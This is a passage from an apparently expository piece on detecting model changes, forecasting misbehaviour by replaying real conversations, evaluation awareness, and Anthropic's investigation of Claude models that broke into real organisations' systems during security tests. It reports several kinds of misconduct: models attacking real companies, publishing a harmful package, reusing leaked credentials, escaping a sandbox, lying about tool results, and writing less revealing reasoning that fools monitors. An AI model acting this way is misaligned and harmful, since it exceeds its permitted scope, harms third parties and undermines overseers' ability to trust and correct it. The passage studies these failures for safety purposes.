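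Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this confused behaviour with capability. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-prime numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model put ordinary text around it, without testing whether the code was correct.

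Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the figures above come from that fuller test. This answers part of the criticism, because a model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50%. But they drew the new numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of the composite numbers are even and can be recognised from their last digit. The March model could therefore do well on the fuller test without being able to recognise a hard composite number. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors from their test.

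Both sides agree that the behaviour changed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can harm users as much as a lost capability, because a product that depends on a particular prompt may stop working. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. An alarm from fixed prompts shows that the system now answers those prompts differently. Testers have to vary the wording and the questions to find out whether it has lost a capability.

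Fixed prompts miss changes in what users send, as well as faults that occur only in conditions the prompts do not reproduce. One-message tests, for example, would never have triggered the deletion of Claude's reasoning, because nobody resumes those tests after an hour.

### Testing a model from outside

People who use a model through an API usually cannot inspect its weights, but they can repeat fixed prompts to check whether they are still getting the same system. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard statistical test to compare text samples generated on different dates. Newer methods need much less text.

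*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In the laboratory it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers checked 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights are public. The two providers that answered their questions would not give details. The method works only where an API returns these probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

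Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes from output tokens alone. They tell the server to always pick the most likely token, and look for inputs where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. Tiny numerical differences decide which token comes out, so the answer varies. After even a small change to the model, it usually gives the same token every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five such inputs three times a day each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had switched to a different model.

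Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test resellers that might secretly substitute a cheaper model. They ask five questions 50 times each, and each question calls for a simple choice, such as a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. Across 16 recent models, the test detected most substitutions, for less than five cents per check on the models whose costs they examined. But when they kept GPT-6 Sol and added a persona or a long neutral passage to its instructions, the test reported a mismatch every time. Miao and colleagues say the test cannot distinguish a different model from a change in the software around it.

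These methods therefore support the behaviour-only view up to a point. They show that the system has changed since last year's safety evaluation and needs to be evaluated again, but they provide little information about how to repair it.

Even a dated model name does not guarantee a fixed system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI models over two months, each with a label meant to identify the configuration that produced it. One dated version of GPT-4o returned 37 different labels, and one dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. A new label does not necessarily mean new weights, or even noticeably different answers. The hourly checks of 2025 found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but constant rotation between configurations would look like noise in a test designed to find sudden jumps.

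Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could run models on secure hardware that signs a record of the exact weights and settings behind each answer. This would reveal any change to the weights or settings, but only if the provider cooperates.

None of the outside tests would have reliably detected Claude's declines. At 15 requests a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would appear in one test request about every eight days. In 2026, tests through the API would have bypassed Claude Code.

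### What users send and what goes wrong

A monitor of live input tracks changes in the mix of conversations, such as the share that are long and emotional or that involve medical questions. It can give a warning before any harm occurs. In the worked example, it would detect the rise in emotional chats but not the new weights. It would have missed all six of the changes behind Claude's declines, because none of them started with users.

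Such a monitor would also miss changes within a category, such as a shift from mild to severe emotional chats if it counted both together. If a language model sorts the conversations, an update to that model can look like a change in what people write. The developer can check for this by having the updated model re-sort some old conversations.

The third kind of monitor counts bad outcomes in live use, such as forbidden refunds, security flaws or complaints, so it can detect a change from any source. User reports are a rough version of this, and they led Anthropic to investigate in both episodes. They were slow to do so because, in August 2025 and again in March 2026, the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

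Complaints can also rise when nothing has changed. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. But the 2026 complaints about Claude Code turned out to have real causes. Users also don't complain about harm they enjoy, such as flattery, or never notice, such as an obstacle left out of a report. It would be better to have reviewers judge a random sample of conversations by the same criteria every time, with the users' permission or with software that protects their privacy.

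### How many conversations it takes

Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations go wrong and the developer wants to know if this rises to 2%. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two rates. The number of conversations to check from each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. Here n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations each from before and after.

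A developer who makes this comparison every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Allowing a false alarm in only one comparison in 1,000 reduces that to about one every three years, but raises n to about 5,000.

Faults that affect a small part of the traffic are much harder to find. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, where 10% of conversations go wrong instead of 1%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, and detecting that takes about 310,000 conversations from each period. If the log records which kind of server answered, the developer can compare the two kinds directly and needs only about 100 conversations from each. Recording the details of the context is therefore useful even before anyone suspects a fault in it.

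### Reading the alarms together

| Fixed prompts | What users send | Bad outcomes | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed | same | more | weights, serving stack or scaffolding |
| same | changed | more | new uses that the system handles badly |
| same | same | more | conditions the prompts leave out, or a change in how people report problems |
| changed | same | same | a harmless change, or harm that nobody is counting |
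| changed | changed | more | both the system and its use, including their interaction |

The third row fits the deleted reasoning in Claude Code, and the fourth fits a model that has learned to flatter. Running the fixed prompts through both the product and the API narrows down the cause further. If only the product's answers have changed, the scaffolding is probably responsible.

A row in the table suggests a cause but does not establish it. Bad outcomes may rise when users change what they send, yet still come from a fault that the fixed prompts missed. To check, the developer can change one part and keep the rest the same, as Anthropic did when it removed single lines from the system prompt, or replay real conversations through the old and new versions, as OpenAI does to forecast behaviour before a release.

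## Measuring behaviour across deployment: OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Someone with the behaviour-only view wants to know how often a system will misbehave across everything people use it for, but this can't be measured directly before a new model is released. OpenAI instead gives the new model real conversations that people had with its predecessor, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

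### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard everything after it, including the old model's reply. Software strips out identifying details. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, then writes a new reply.

The researchers automatically search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before and add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, they write fixed instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

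The notation r(X → Y) means the rate at which model X misbehaves when it answers conversations recorded with model Y. In the earlier worked example, r(new → old) is 2.4%, the new model's rate on the old mix of chats. Replay would have revealed that figure before release, but not the eventual 5.2%, because the mix of chats also changed.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, Codex and chats with attached files. The results therefore cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models.

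The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results.

OpenAI's researchers compared replay with a set of difficult prompts used in the company's system cards, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

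The gap is smaller than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored zero, so the prompts indicated no direction of change. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change. Across all 27 cases, including those where little changed, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

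Replay also forecasts the rates themselves, which difficult prompts cannot do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
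|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. It became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and replay predicted nearly all of the increase. Replay also predicted that encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly rarer, but it more than doubled. Replay underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as though it had searched for something.

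Williams and colleagues also tried simply predicting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better on average. It came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore mainly useful for warning that a rate is about to change. When a new model behaves much like the old one, the old model's rates predict its behaviour about as well.

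The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing replayed conversations would have caught it before release. But it was the only new kind they know of in the whole period, and it was fairly common.

### Tracing the forecast errors

To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The weights and the conversations were then the right ones, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the replay environment. They could separate the two sources of error like this:

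r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

Here r(5.4) is the rate in real use. The first factor on the right is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, and the second is the error from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking must therefore include at least an eightfold error from the environment. The threefold error on emotional reliance is also larger than 2.5-fold, so it can't be due to changed conversations alone.

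The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed it. The difference was in the serving stack, as were the faults that made Claude worse in August 2025. Anyone who ignored it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-5.4's weights.

Here the researchers applied attribution to a forecast instead of a product. They needed to separate the two kinds of error because an unrealistic environment requires better engineering, while outdated conversations need to be replaced with newer ones.

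Newer conversations might help a good deal. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks, so users did not necessarily cause the variation. A developer who only compared live rates before and after a release could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new weights.

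### Different models, same conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay that compared two models directly, using 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn. According to the card, this allows a comparison "without the confounding effects" of monitoring real usage, where the two models would receive different tasks.

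A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Each model ran with its own system prompt, so some of the improvement could come from the prompt. Running both models with the same prompt would isolate the effect of the weights. But OpenAI's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra, because employees get the model and its prompt together.

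A bigger reason for caution is that the monitor identified misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

Someone with the behaviour-only view could say that replay is their method. It samples the deployment distribution, runs the system and counts the harm, without anyone having to explain why a model lies about tools. The old conversations stay fixed because they are the only ones available.

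That is a fair description of the aim, since OpenAI wants to know the total rate after release. But the forecast depends on separating the model, which will change on release day, from the conversations, which should stay roughly the same. On the behaviour-only view, this distinction makes no practical difference. Without it, the researchers could not have said what r(5.4 → 5.2) measures or worked out why it was sometimes wrong.

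### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem for any behavioural measurement because a test is also a context. If a model behaves differently when it notices signs of a test, the results don't measure how it behaves with its users.

In one of three measurements of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations wrongly labelled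 as evaluations involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

The other two measures are based on the model's written reasoning. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It engaged in metagaming, which means reasoning about how its work will be graded or overseen, in up to 76% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

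Replay was less effective at hiding the test from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Codex comparison, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this removes only awareness that a model stated in its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes there.

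OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

### Changed users and rare failures

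Replay cannot cover conversations that have not happened yet. A new feature, a news event or the start of the school year can change what people ask for, and people may use a more capable model for tasks its predecessor could not handle. Changes in conversations caused modest errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a big jump in capability.

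Each replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies. Suppose the new model flatters people a little more at every turn. After 20 turns, a user may be making plans that they would never have mentioned to the old model. Replay could miss this because it tests only one new reply, in a conversation the old model helped to shape. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is some reassurance about the average across all of ChatGPT, but the average would dilute any effect confined to long emotional chats.

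Replay also cannot reliably measure rare failures, because the sample may contain too few of them. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Researchers could replay a larger share of risky conversations than occurs in real use, then adjust the estimated failure rate to correct for this. This would help only if the old conversations can provoke the failure, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for the most severe risks.

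### Agents that act on files and tools

An agent's next step depends on the files, websites and services it is working with, and these will have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI also cannot let an untested model act on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict.

Instead, another language model simulates the tools' responses. For a study of 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. It could run harmless commands in the copied code and report the real results. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when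 it had all of them, about the same as random guessing. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

Realism should be hardest to achieve when a model does something new, because the original session then contains little for the simulator to copy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they were blocked by the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off working environment. This one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. A replay could have forecast it only if the simulator had predicted how the sandbox would respond to an attack that no earlier model had managed.

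OpenAI paused access to the model and added safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. But OpenAI notes that a replay does not always lead to the same action, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard worked.

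### A version for outside evaluators

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators collected them from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats.

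Forecasts from replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

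GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real deployment, even though the WildChat conversations were more than two years old and came from other people. The attribution view predicts this if the habit is in the weights, because the habit should then appear even with users who had nothing to do with its discovery.

The method's errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they have little in common with a long coding session. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for concealed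 uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the answers. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or only that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models when judging the answers. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic, so Anthropic and Google would have to make the same check on theirs before anyone could rely on WildChat to estimate how often Claude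 or Gemini misbehaves in use.

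## Claude's intrusions during security tests: an attribution revised

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about situations that rarely arise in them. In one such situation, Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Within six weeks it published three accounts of the cause. It first attributed the break-ins mainly to the test environment. After experiments that changed the context and the model separately, it attributed them to the models' reasoning as well.

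### Four intrusions through an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computers. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on the simulated network of a fictional company, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic ran such exercises in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic left off the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure everything the models could do.

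The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found another, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious. The four incidents were:

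- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times during the run to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It ended up entering an outsider's machine and reading personal information about one person.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at its fictional company and attacked a real one with almost the same name. It did this in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it deleted a user's account.
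- Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, published a harmful package in the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.
- A research model that Anthropic uses internally lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into a neighbouring system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped.

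Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to reconsider.

### Three explanations in six weeks

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, part of what earlier sections call scaffolding. The company reasoned that models told they had no internet access could "arguably reasonably" assume that real systems were simulated.

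Some facts in that first report already fitted badly with its attribution. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. Anthropic thought this was consistent with newer models responding better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

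A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as failures of both operational security and alignment. The models had shown motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. But Anthropic still thought the environment had contributed, and did not yet know how much the models had worked out about where they were.

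Anthropic published the full investigation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It names two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, which is continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before.

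The September report keeps the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The incidents required both the open connection and the models' conduct. Anthropic withdrew a narrower claim, that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

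### Why the models' own accounts were not enough

Throughout its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each response the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the record, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three of them (about 1%) that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

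The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the context. Some of the difference would be reasonable in any investigator, since the separate copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet. But that prompt was there from the start, and the model's answers kept changing long afterwards. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. That fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the package was published.

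The answers also depended on who was supposed to be reading them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back its plans.

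Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description of them as real. This is weak evidence, because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

The company still trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but it no longer treats them as sufficient.

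One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks records after the event for sabotage and reckless actions, had the same weakness as the company's July report. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged around 1% of the actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### The same model with an edited record

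If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought the internet was simulated, convincing it that the internet was real should have changed its actions. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which meant restarting the model from a chosen point in the record, editing what it had just seen, and counting what it did next. Another Claude model wrote the tools' responses, so nothing real was at risk.

One of the chosen points was action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When the record was left unedited, the model noted in about 11% of replays that its target might be real. Adding technical details that pointed to the real internet raised this to 88%, but the share of replays in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding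 regardless".

This result is the best evidence against the July explanation, though "might be real" is a weak admission. When Anthropic then asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of replays with the added evidence and 10% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence changed what the model wrote about the internet much more than what it said about harm.

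A blunter edit did work. Anthropic added a line stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Timing also mattered. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

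Opus 4.7 responded to something else. It already knew that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers. But it also said in 75% that it had permission, on the grounds that the company shared its target's name and could be reached from the exercise. So Anthropic varied the evidence about permission:

| Edit to the record | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, scan or get past a login |
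|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the site denying authorisation | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while the notice removed most of the harmful actions, and what remained was mainly reading pages. The exact percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row. If there were 48, the 2% is a single replay, and a true rate of up to about 6% could still have produced the zeros.

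Resampling also undid the July report's most hopeful finding, that the research model stopped when it recognised a real company. That finding came from a single run. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely.

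Permission to quit had a much larger effect. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time, within four turns of its target disappearing. The Opus 4.6 run suggests the same remedy, since that model tried to leave but could not.

Each of the three models therefore needed a different change to its context, even though they had done much the same thing. An operator who applied the lesson of the Mythos 5 case and stated clearly what was real would not have restrained Opus 4.7.

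### The same record with different models

Anthropic also kept the records fixed and changed the weights. It gave nine models the records up to a point just before a harmful step and let each produce one turn. The table shows roughly how often a model held back:

| Record replayed | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
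| Opus 4.7 | 17% | about 48% | 82% |

The weights clearly matter, because the context is the same within each row. But Opus 5 held back every time on one record and almost never on another, which is an interaction like the one in the worked example. Someone with only the Mythos 5 record would have concluded that Opus 5 had solved the problem.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models from the incidents. Anthropic chose these moments because those models had gone wrong there, while the other models were continuing a record they had not written. The rates are imprecise, too. At action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of these replays but acted outside its environment in about 45% of the replays with edited evidence, where Anthropic counted a different outcome over five turns. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

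To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated version in which they could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. An automated tester simulated the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

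Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a step in steady progress. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, although versions of both had been involved in real intrusions. Models could finish another set of simulated tasks only by probing the limits of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's figures show a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although its text calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try.

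Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these rates. The automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that does harm only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation may be less dangerous than the rates imply, but the real incidents show that models can be wrong about whether they are in one.

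### A test with the internet switched on

About three days after Anthropic began its search, Mythos 5 misbehaved in another test, this one run by UK AISI itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

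A false statement about internet access cannot explain this incident, because the institute had deliberately left the connection open. The incident is the closest thing to an independent check on the September findings, since it involved the same model in an environment that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had built.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran their own replays for the institute. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the task with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces added, the model usually described the attack as harmful and out of scope if asked. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When they also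 added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A test made up only of questions would have missed this, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* would predict.

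Anthropic's replays of the same incident suggest that a warning works much better before an attack begins than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning about harm to real people was placed in its notes beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Changing the model had an effect comparable to that of an early warning. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from a point where Mythos 5 attacked in 83%.

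The newer Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the result.

### Remedies for the environment and for the model

In July, almost everything Anthropic promised concerned the environment: more monitoring of test records, better tools for investigating them and closer checks on suppliers. By September it had a second set of remedies, aimed at the models. Many of the two sets' items answer the same weakness from different sides:

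| Weakness | Change to the environment | Work on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet was open | sealed test environments, checked before every evaluation | training tasks that teach the model to respect boundaries |
| The prompt set no limits | written scope: targets, permitted actions and network limits | repair of training tasks that reward cheating |
| Some tasks had become impossible | proof beforehand that the task can be solved | impossible training tasks that reward only giving up |
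| Nobody noticed at the time | live monitors that block an action and end the run | pre-release tests with no solution inside the scope |

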